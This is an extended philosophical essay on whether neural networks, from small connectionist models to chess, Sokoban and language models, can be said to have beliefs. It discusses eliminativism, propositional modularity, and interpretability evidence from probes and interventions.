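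Ramsey and colleagues also make an argument about generalisations. Psychologists who use the older models assume that if someone is told that the policeman arrested the hippie, she will probably remember it. They treat the people who remember this as a natural group, about which there can be laws. But we could train any number of networks that accept "Dogs have fur", by adding other propositions to the training set or removing them. Ramsey and colleagues say that to the connectionist these networks are a "chaotically disjunctive set", with nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe and that would support such laws.

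The conclusion is *eliminativism*, the view that there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat. Replacing a theory does not always mean rejecting the things it described. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concluded that the planets did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which kind of case one is dealing with is a judgement call. They think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, because nothing in the new theory is similar enough to them.

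"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" argues that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist. It offers no evidence that human memory does work this way. The argument applies only to networks that spread information across many weights, whose individual units don't represent anything in particular, and which are meant as theories of thinking itself. Someone who takes a network to describe only the hardware could still find separate beliefs at a higher level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that feedforward networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so beliefs might reappear in any network adequate for human thought. This objection doesn't refute the conditional claim, but it gives us less reason to worry that beliefs don't exist.

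The codes weaken the comparison of Networks A and B. "Eggs" is 11001000, and no other property has a one in either of the first two places. An input unit with an activation of 0 has no influence, so the eight weights from those two units to the hidden layer do not affect the other sixteen propositions. An engineer could change only these weights so that Network B classified "Fish have eggs" as false, leaving its outputs for the other sixteen unchanged. The same weights would affect its output for "Dogs have eggs", so they are more like an entry for eggs than a belief about fish. The effect is also an accident of this code, and a different code would remove it. Still, Network B can lose its extra proposition without losing any of the others, which is one of the things that separate beliefs were supposed to allow.

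### Three weights and two propositions

A smaller example shows what sharing weights does and does not rule out. It is only an illustration, with no hidden units and no bias. The network's weights are w = (0.5, 1, −0.5), and it says yes to an input x when

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ > 0

Let the code for proposition p be (1, 1, 0) and the code for q be (0, 1, 1). The score for p is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the score for q is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network outputs yes for both. Both answers depend on the middle weight.

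| Weights | Score for p | Score for q | Says yes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | p and q |
| 0.5, −0.2, −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | p |
| 0.5, −1, −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | neither |
| −2, 1, −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | q |

Lowering the middle weight to −0.2 makes the network stop accepting q but not p, and lowering it to −1 makes it stop accepting both. Lowering the first weight to −2 makes it stop accepting p but not q. The network can therefore lose either proposition and keep the other, even though it has no separate record of either. So if Henry forgets where the keys are, that does not show that his brain had a separate record of their location.

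Clouseau's case is harder to apply to the network, because it is unclear whether accepting q plays any part when the network accepts p. The middle weight added 1 to the score for p, and the network would not accept q without that weight. But the weight is equally responsible for the network's accepting p, and we have no reason to count it as the network's information about q on this occasion.

### Replies that defend the attribution

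Andy Clark proposed a way to pick out the beliefs that cause an action without finding a separate part for each. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* illustrates this with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would still have dialled if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. On Clark's proposal, the first belief was therefore a cause of her action and the second was not, however her brain stores them.

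Stich replies that this test fails when a person has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then imply that the belief about the train was not a cause, even though it was the one he used. This is a familiar problem for tests that identify causes by what would have happened without them, and it would arise even if Clouseau's beliefs were sentences in a filing cabinet. Clark therefore needs a better test, but the example doesn't show that the difficulty comes from networks.

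Shared weights cause a further problem, because a network can lack a belief in several ways. Without accepting q, the three-weight network would still accept p if its middle weight were −0.2, but not if that weight were −1. We could stipulate that only the smallest change in the weights counts. The smallest change that loses q takes 0.25 off each of the last two weights, which leaves the score for p at 1.25, so accepting q was not a cause of accepting p. But the smallest change that loses p takes 0.75 off each of the first two weights, which lowers the score for q to −0.25. The test therefore implies that accepting p *was* a cause of accepting q, although the network did not infer either from the other. The test gives sensible results for the crash and the cats, since their codes would presumably have little in common.

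Smolensky responded to the argument about generalisations in a paper subtitled "A Case for Belief". He proposed that "believes p" names a region of *weight space*, in which each point is one possible setting of a network's weights. This space has three dimensions for the three-weight network and 73 for Network A, counting biases. In the three-weight network, the settings that accept p are all those on one side of the plane where w·p = 0. With hidden units the boundary can curve, but the settings that accept "Dogs have fur" still form a definite region, which contains both Network A and Network B. So the two networks have something in common that we can describe mathematically.

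We can also make generalisations about such regions. Suppose we train the three-weight network on p by adding a tenth of p's code to its weights. Whatever the starting weights, this raises the score for p by 0.2 and the score for q by 0.1. Any network of this kind that learns p therefore moves closer to accepting q. With enough of this training, it will always come to accept p, much as people tend to remember what they are told. These laws are modest, and the first depends on how we coded the propositions, but both hold for networks with very different weights. I think this answers the charge that the networks are a chaotic collection.

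A setting of the weights belongs to the region for p because of how the network answers, not because any part of the network has the content p. Smolensky thus gives a precise meaning to attributing the belief that p to a network, with a mathematical account of which networks the attribution fits. Stich and the philosopher Ted Warfield replied to both Clark and Smolensky that their proposals still do not provide the functionally discrete states that common sense requires. This seems right for Smolensky's proposal. The three-weight network is one point in two overlapping regions, and its being in the region for p is not a separate state that could have an effect while its being in the region for q had none.

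Ramsey and colleagues gave a similar answer to the suggestion that a belief is the network's disposition to respond in a certain way to a proposition. The disposition lasts, as a belief should, but the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so we can't say that one disposition was active and another was not. A dispositionalist can accept this and still call the disposition a belief. But she would have to give up the idea that Clouseau used one belief rather than the other, or explain it differently, perhaps by what he was paying attention to.

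One can also reject the premise about common sense. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Egan defends a "minimalist" view, on which everyday psychology commits us to little about how the mind is built and is compatible with connectionism. She points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary ideas about physical objects, yet we don't conclude that there are no tables or chairs. Dennett can make the same reply, since he requires only that attributing beliefs should predict what people do. But the Clouseau example has some force against such an undemanding view, because lawyers, historians and couples argue about which of a person's reasons led them to act, and they seem to think the question has an answer.

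### Replies that look inside the network

Other critics looked for structures in the network that might count as representations. Ramsey and colleagues concede that the network could contain a hidden scheme for storing beliefs separately. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone inspecting the memory might never guess where it was. Yet an expert could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. They say that finding such a scheme in a network like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must show that one is likely.

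The comparison separates distribution from superposition. The sentence in the word processor is *distributed* because it occupies many places, but it is not *superposed* on other sentences, since each place holds part of only one. Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that only superposition could cause trouble for explanations that cite particular stored information, and that even superposition does not make such explanations illegitimate. He was answering a stronger claim that Ramsey made in 1997. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey held that people may attribute symbolic representations to networks, but that these attributions play no part in legitimate explanations of what the networks do.

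We might identify a belief with the pattern of activation across the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. We could treat these numbers as a point in a four-dimensional space and say that the point represents the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about other things. A network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, so its patterns can't be the many beliefs that a person has at once.

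Clark used such patterns differently, to find what networks with different weights have in common. He followed the analysis of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Its hidden units as a whole took on one characteristic kind of pattern for vowels and another for consonants, though no single unit stood for either. Researchers find these groups by *cluster analysis*, which sorts patterns by how similar they are. The encyclopedia describes work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who found strongly similar patterns of activation even in networks with different structures that had learned the same task.

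This is a better candidate for representation than a region of weight space. The patterns are internal states with fairly clear content, and later units respond to them. Shea argued in 2007 that the clusters, rather than particular patterns or units, carry content in such networks. But "vowel" is a category, not a proposition, and a vowel pattern disappears when the next letter arrives. NETtalk seems to represent the letter it is reading as a vowel without storing any belief about vowels in a separate place. Stich and Warfield's demand for discrete beliefs is therefore still unmet, although the claim that distributed networks contain no representations looks much too strong.

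Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel built simulated networks and argued that distributed representations can be causally discrete, so that one piece of stored information affects what the network does on a given occasion while another does not. If they are right, a network could use one belief and not another, as Clouseau uses his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel. Saidel had already argued, in *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism* (1993), that explanations by belief and desire can be appropriate even if a connectionist model of the mind is correct. Ramsey replied that the features of Forster and Saidel's model with separate causal roles were not truly distributed.

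The outcome of this exchange depends on how much sharing a network needs before its storage counts as distributed. In Network A, "Cats have fur" switches on eight input units and "Fish have scales" six, but only two of these units are the same. Of the weights from the input layer, 32 help produce the first answer and 24 help produce the second, with eight in common. So even here the two answers have largely separate causes, at least before the hidden layer, though almost all those weights are also used for other propositions. Forster and Saidel need only one network that is distributed by a reasonable standard and has separate causes for different answers. Ramsey can exclude such a network by requiring that everything be shared, but his conditional then covers fewer models, and the brain is less likely to be one of them.

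Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take up the same issue for present-day networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation over suitable vehicles inside it and, like Forster and Saidel, answer in terms of cause and effect.

### From missing parts to missing beliefs

Even if the brain had no discrete states of this sort, it would not immediately follow that people have no beliefs. In the paper where he answered Clark, Stich says he had come to doubt this inference. Eliminativists often assume that a word in a theory refers only to things that fit most of what the theory says. On that assumption, if common sense is mostly wrong about beliefs, there are none. But a strict version of this rule would imply that almost nothing our theories describe exists, since nearly every theory contains some mistakes.

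The philosopher William Lycan takes the opposite view. He thinks "belief" refers to some kind of information-bearing inner state that we only dimly understand, as "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew any chemistry. If so, discovering that beliefs are not discrete would not show that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues had objected that by this standard we could say phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, was really oxygen and they had just been wrong about its properties. Ramsey and colleagues had hoped for a theory of reference between the two extremes.

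Stich now thought there was no correct theory of reference for such cases. If so, the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false, because nothing settles what "belief" refers to. He did not withdraw the argument that Networks A and B lack propositional modularity, and he still thought Clark had failed to find it in them.

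## Checking attributions against the insides of trained networks

Network A had 73 adjustable numbers, while today's networks can have hundreds of billions. But researchers can record every activation in a network this large and change any of them while it runs, which they can't do with a brain. They can then check a claim such as "it plans ahead" against what happens inside the network.

### Probes and interventions

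A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a chess network registers that a king is in check. We run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations g at one layer, and label each position "check" or "no check". We look for weights w that make w·g high for the first group and low for the second. If the same weights sort new positions correctly, we can decode the variable from that layer.

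This doesn't yet show that the network represents the variable, because the probe may be computing it instead. The position determines whether the king is in check, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from a bare copy of the board. We made the same mistake when we read an adding machine as a multiplier and did the multiplying ourselves. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

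A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose a small network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs whether their sum is more than 10. Its hidden layer stores the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, but its output unit uses only s. A probe can recover x perfectly, since x = (s + d)/2, yet we could set d to any number without changing the network's output. Similarly, a probe could decode "the power supply is sound" from the number of the fault-finding program's next instruction, although the program uses that number only to fetch the instruction.

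An *intervention* tests whether a network uses an internal state. Researchers change the state and see whether the network's behaviour changes as they would expect from the state's supposed content. The behaviour has to change in that particular way, since damage to almost any part of a network will alter its output somehow.

An intervention can change a network's output as we would expect if the network used x, even when it uses only the sum, s. Raising both s and d by 1 raises the probe's reading of x by 1, and the network responds as if x had grown. Raising d alone by 2 raises the reading just as much but has no effect on the output.

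### Planning judged by behaviour

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban through rewards alone. The network was *model-free*, meaning they gave it no model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

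They openly took a "behaviourist approach" to whether it planned, looking at what it could do rather than defining planning by its mechanism. They said a planner should be able to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen. A rival design with built-in components for simulating the future solved 84 per cent. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it did about 5 per cent better on medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not benefit from waiting.

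Dennett would presumably say that a definition of planning should not exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. But that would leave open how the network chooses its moves, because a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same results as planning.

### Finding the plans and changing them

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. The network had three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 grid, and ran three rounds of computation per move. They counted a system as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

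The researchers guessed that the network would keep track of two variables for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could also take the value "never". Because both variables concern the future, the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the game.

Their probes used only the 32 numbers for a square and predicted both variables far better than probes given the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares improved the predictions only slightly. The network therefore seems to store its information about each square at the matching place in its own grid.

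When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board, the directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some examples, the network first formed an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the network had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate over the fifteen extra rounds of computation. This probably explains why extra time had helped the earlier network.

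To find out whether the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. They tested 200 levels with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box.

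| Layer changed | Player takes long route: trained probe | Player takes long route: random probe | Box takes long route: trained probe | Box takes long route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of these vectors must have worked quite well. In the paper's examples of the "never" vector, the rest of the decoded plan changes to fit the new route. A vector that merely repelled the player from a few squares, as a wall would, could explain this only if the network then planned around those squares.

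Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved during training and found that it began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when the probes began to work well. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network has states about what it will do and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly selected examples. Sokoban suits this kind of search unusually well, because the network's grid has the same layout as the board.

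### Looking ahead in chess

Chess engines usually look ahead by running a search program that tries out moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network can learn to look ahead without such a program. They removed the search from the engine Leela Chess Zero and studied its network, which proposes moves after processing a position once.

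In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The question is whether the network chooses the knight move partly because of a state that concerns the rook move.

Leela's network processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them, so the researchers could look for that state at h4. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version could not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used *activation patching*, running Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position.

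At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move would end, averaged only 0.55.

One component in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single number controlling this transfer to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a copy of Leela with random weights.

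*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network considers fifth and seventh moves, and more than one line of play. Cruz's probes could also decode some of the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies showed no significant direct effect, so we don't know that the network uses this information to choose its move.

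Cruz found that the effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 component mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Such captures occurred in 83 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, compared with 47 per cent of the larger set from which they selected the hard ones. The claim that the network looks ahead is therefore well supported for some tactical positions, but we can't infer that it holds for every position.

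The remark "It thinks it should get its queen out early" would be harder to test in this way. The third move differs from puzzle to puzzle, so researchers can label the puzzles by it and train a probe. A standing belief about queens would have the same content in every position, so the labels would not vary and a probe could not be trained on them. Researchers could instead look for the cause of a network's early queen moves and alter that cause. But finding the cause would not show that it had the same content as the remark. In Cummins's aggressive program, the cause was a scoring rule that did not mention queens.

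### Solutions that the network finds but does not play

A chess network can compute a winning move in an earlier layer and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each of Leela's layers into a choice of move, as if the later layers had contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer gave the right move but the final output did not. In nearly half of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

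They repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found much the same signs of look-ahead. Patching the third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles that Leela solved. Saying that Leela missed the winning line would therefore be a fair description of its play but wrong about what the network had computed.

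Sandmann and colleagues thought the late layers favoured safe moves, because Leela often chose a quiet move where a sacrifice would have won. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8, another chess engine, which scores positions on features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change each score on average. The early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, and the late layers safer ones.

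They then altered the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

"It thinks it should play safe" now looks like a good description of Leela, but the evidence for it differs from that for look-ahead. The researchers inferred the preference from the moves each layer favours, and they say they don't know how the network represents safety. Their intervention shows that something at layer 13 affects how cautiously Leela plays. It doesn't show that any state there has the content that safety matters, so the description could be true in the same way as the remark about the queen.

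### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

We can ask the same question about what a network knows of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation,

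F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. It would be natural to say that the network knows this law.

Vafa and colleagues tested this by studying how the network learned new tasks. According to Newton, the state of the bodies (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines what happens next. A network that relied on the state should treat two orbits alike when their states are similar. The researchers made 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each task and looked at its answers for other orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

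They also trained the network further to predict the force itself. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to another learner, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

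If we said that the network knows the law of gravity, we would wrongly expect it to use the law for other purposes, such as calculating a force. In Evans's terms, a belief should serve many projects, but this network's ability serves mainly one.

We can still recover the law from the network's predictions. Suppose it predicts that a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 takes one year to complete it, and that a planet at radius 4 takes eight years. The acceleration towards the sun is proportional to r/T², where T is the time for one orbit. This gives 1 for the first planet and 4/64, or 1/16, for the second. The second planet is four times as far from the sun and has a sixteenth of the acceleration, as Newton's law requires. The experiment gives no evidence that the network itself does this calculation.

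The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves often made mistakes when reconstructing the board, but the boards they produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have kept enough information to play legally without tracking every disc.

A network can fail these tests and still have an internal state for force, because further training may not use that state. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues coded positions. Vafa's group divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which intervals were adjacent. Even after training, a probe could recover the coordinates from these codes only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86.

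Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary continuous coordinates, with noise added to the inputs. Some networks received up to 100 earlier positions, and others received only the last two.

| Positions available | R² for decoding force | R² for decoding the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They call the first kind of network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second kind Newtonian. The Keplerian networks made better predictions, so an observer who judged by accuracy alone would have wrongly credited them with discovering forces.

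However, all this evidence comes from probes, and there is a simple reason why a probe might find the force. Over short intervals of length Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt²

A linear probe can read the force's direction and strength along each axis from a network that retains the last two positions and has calculated the next one. The probes also recovered the total strength of the force, which is harder to explain this way. But we would still need an intervention to show that the network uses force. For example, researchers could double the decoded force and see whether the predicted path bends twice as sharply.

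### The world-model theorem

Jonathan Richens and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent competent at enough goals must have a model of its environment. They define a *world model* as the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action, and prove that the agent's choices are enough to recover such a model.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the transition probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and its choices involve no chance. It must also be able to pursue every goal up to a certain *depth* n, which is roughly the number of sequential steps in a goal. For each of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

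For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability p. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left, pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most k times, or it can turn right, pull the lever 100 times and have the door open more than k times. Its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent will turn right when k is 29 or less and left when k is 30 or more. By varying k, we can find where the agent switches and estimate that p is about 0.3.

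A less competent agent may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one, because its chance of success would then fall too low. The theorem limits the error in the estimate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. When the depth n is 1, the formula sets no limit. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and shows that it holds even if they are competent at fewer goals.

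Richens and colleagues conclude that a world model "must be encoded in the activations" of such an agent, because its choices depend on them. I don't think this follows if "encoded" means that the agent represents the model. In any one run, the activations need only determine what the agent does about the goal it has just received. We found p by comparing the agent's choices for many goals, so no single run has to contain a state that stands for 0.3. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, but it would have no entry for the door's probability.

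The theorem does support an unusually strong semantic characterisation. The agent has to succeed in the real environment at goals we choose, and its choices fix the probabilities we attribute to it to within a known error. By contrast, we could equally well describe the betting machine with a counter as taking its signals to be 80 or 90 per cent accurate.

The theorem also gives some indirect support to the claim that the agent has an internal model. With ten states, an agent could be given any of 10^20 sequences of twenty states to visit. As with Block's machine, no real agent could store a separate answer for each. Recording the probabilities is an obvious alternative, though other compact methods may be possible.

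The theorem and the orbit experiment do not conflict, because they use "world model" differently. In the theorem, a world model only has to predict what happens next, which the orbit network does almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues were looking for the quantities that explain *why* it happens and that would help with other tasks.

To check whether an agent represents the door's probability, researchers could look for a state from which they can decode 0.3 and change it to 0.6. If the agent uses this state, it should now switch from right to left at about k = 60. It should also be more likely to choose routes through the door when pursuing very different goals. The state would then be a common cause of many choices, as Davies required for tacit knowledge. The Sokoban interventions come closest to such a test, but they changed where the network planned to go, not how it represented the effects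 of its moves.

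## What language models can be said to believe

We can ask a language model what it believes, which we can't do with a network that only plays chess or Sokoban. But its answer is behaviour that we have to interpret. A language model first learns to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it is what they want to hear.

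A hypothetical model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. In a new conversation, it answers "Sydney" when asked which city is the seat of Australia's federal government. In a third, a user asks it to play a tourist who has muddled his facts, and it says the capital is Sydney. A good current model should not get such an easy question wrong, but the example lets us apply several theories of belief to the same answers.

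### What the theories require

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare theories of belief in *AI Wellbeing*, as part of an argument about whether an AI system's life can go well or badly. The paper starts with *narrow dispositionalism*, which defines belief by how a system tends to act and reason. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone believes that P if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true.

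On this view, the tourist's answer doesn't count against the model believing that Canberra is the capital, because a person who knew the capital and wanted to play the part well would also say "Sydney". The answer to the reworded question is harder to explain, because no obvious desire accounts for it. Whether the model has the belief then depends on its other dispositions. If it sends people who want to see Parliament House to Canberra, and answers ninety-nine other wordings correctly, we can say that it has the belief and occasionally slips. If half the wordings produce "Sydney", neither "it believes this" nor "it doesn't" describes it well. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) compares such cases to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", and suggests that the model may have beliefs only relative to a context.

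Schwitzgebel's own theory is a form of *wide dispositionalism*, which also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences. If language models are not conscious, then on this theory they are at most borderline believers, no matter how consistently they answer.

Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, recommends Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's work on applying such ideas to language models. By Dennett's procedure, a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text ought to believe that Canberra is the capital. If its purpose is to do what users ask, it also ought to say "Sydney" when playing the tourist. The belief about Canberra and the desire to do what users ask explain two of the three answers, and the interpreter has to treat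 the other as an error.

Interpretationism doesn't require an internal state for each belief (Lederman and Mahowald 2024). *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* considers the view that a language model, like a library, only passes on what people have written. The model's ability to produce new sentences is not a decisive objection, because their meaning may derive from the human text it learned from. New reference is harder for this view to explain. If a user describes an unnamed hill and the model makes up a name for it, nobody has used that name for the hill before. An interpretationist can say that the name refers to the hill because the model intends it to, provided that attributing this intention explains the model's behaviour well.

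According to representationalism, a system believes that Canberra is the capital only if it has an internal state that has this meaning and plays the causal role of a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that *language agents*, which combine a language model with a stored memory, meet this requirement. Their main example is the agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each agent records what it observes as English sentences in a file. The language model selects the relevant sentences, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their replies in its plans.

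The sentences in the file have content and affect what the agent does, in roughly the way we expect of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such an agent has a language of thought, and that this language is English. Their argument is strong for what the agent learns in Smallville, where deleting the record of an invitation could change whom it expects at the party, but weaker for general knowledge. If we deleted "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from the file, the agent would probably still answer "Canberra", because the underlying network learned this in training. The model in our example has no file, so we have to look for its belief in the network, where, as with Network A, there may be no separate record for each fact.

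### The model and the characters it plays

An interpretationist also has to decide what has the beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character who appears in a conversation has them, and that the network producing the character itself has no mind. A character has a mind if its behaviour shows psychological patterns that let us predict it accurately, robustly and without too much effort.

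If a character's mind is a pattern in the conversation, it continues as long as the pattern does, however many networks help to produce it. The paper makes this point in reply to people who call such characters an illusion. They argue that no continuous mind lies behind a character's replies, because several models, or several pathways through one model, may produce them.

On this view, the tourist believes that Sydney is the capital, the usual assistant believes that it is Canberra, and neither contradicts itself. But we could explain away the reworded question just as easily by saying that each conversation has its own assistant with its own beliefs. We would give up a lot to remove one inconsistency, because an assistant could then contradict itself only within one conversation, and we could not use what it believed yesterday to predict what it will say today.

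We may not need to treat the tourist as a separate believer either. We can predict Hamlet's lines from what Hamlet believes without thinking there is a second believer on the stage. The actor's beliefs and purposes explain both why she speaks as Hamlet and why she stops when the fire alarm rings. Suppose the user interrupts the role-play to say that he, the user, really is flying out to visit Parliament and needs to know where to go. If the model drops the role and answers "Canberra", we can explain the whole conversation by one belief and a wish to play along. If it keeps sending him to Sydney, the case for treating the tourist as a separate believer is stronger.

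### Looking for an internal mark of truth

Economists and decision theorists can measure belief without relying on what people say they believe. Wilder points to Leonard Savage's theorem, which shows that anyone with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if maximising expected utility relative to some set of probabilities, which we can call the person's beliefs.

Another method pays people for accurate forecasts. Suppose that someone announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

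p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

This is highest when x = p, so she does best by being honest. If p is 0.7, she expects 79 cents for announcing 0.7 but 70 cents for announcing 1.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They were writing about models that did little besides produce text. An agent that pursues goals over many steps makes more choices from which an interpreter can infer its beliefs. Since researchers can examine and change a model's internals, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark in producing text.

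Some critics think it is pointless to look for beliefs in a language model because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that we can't tell from a system's goal how it achieves it. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they evolved the ability to track some truths because it helped them do so. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model to predict text. Whether any model does this is an empirical question.

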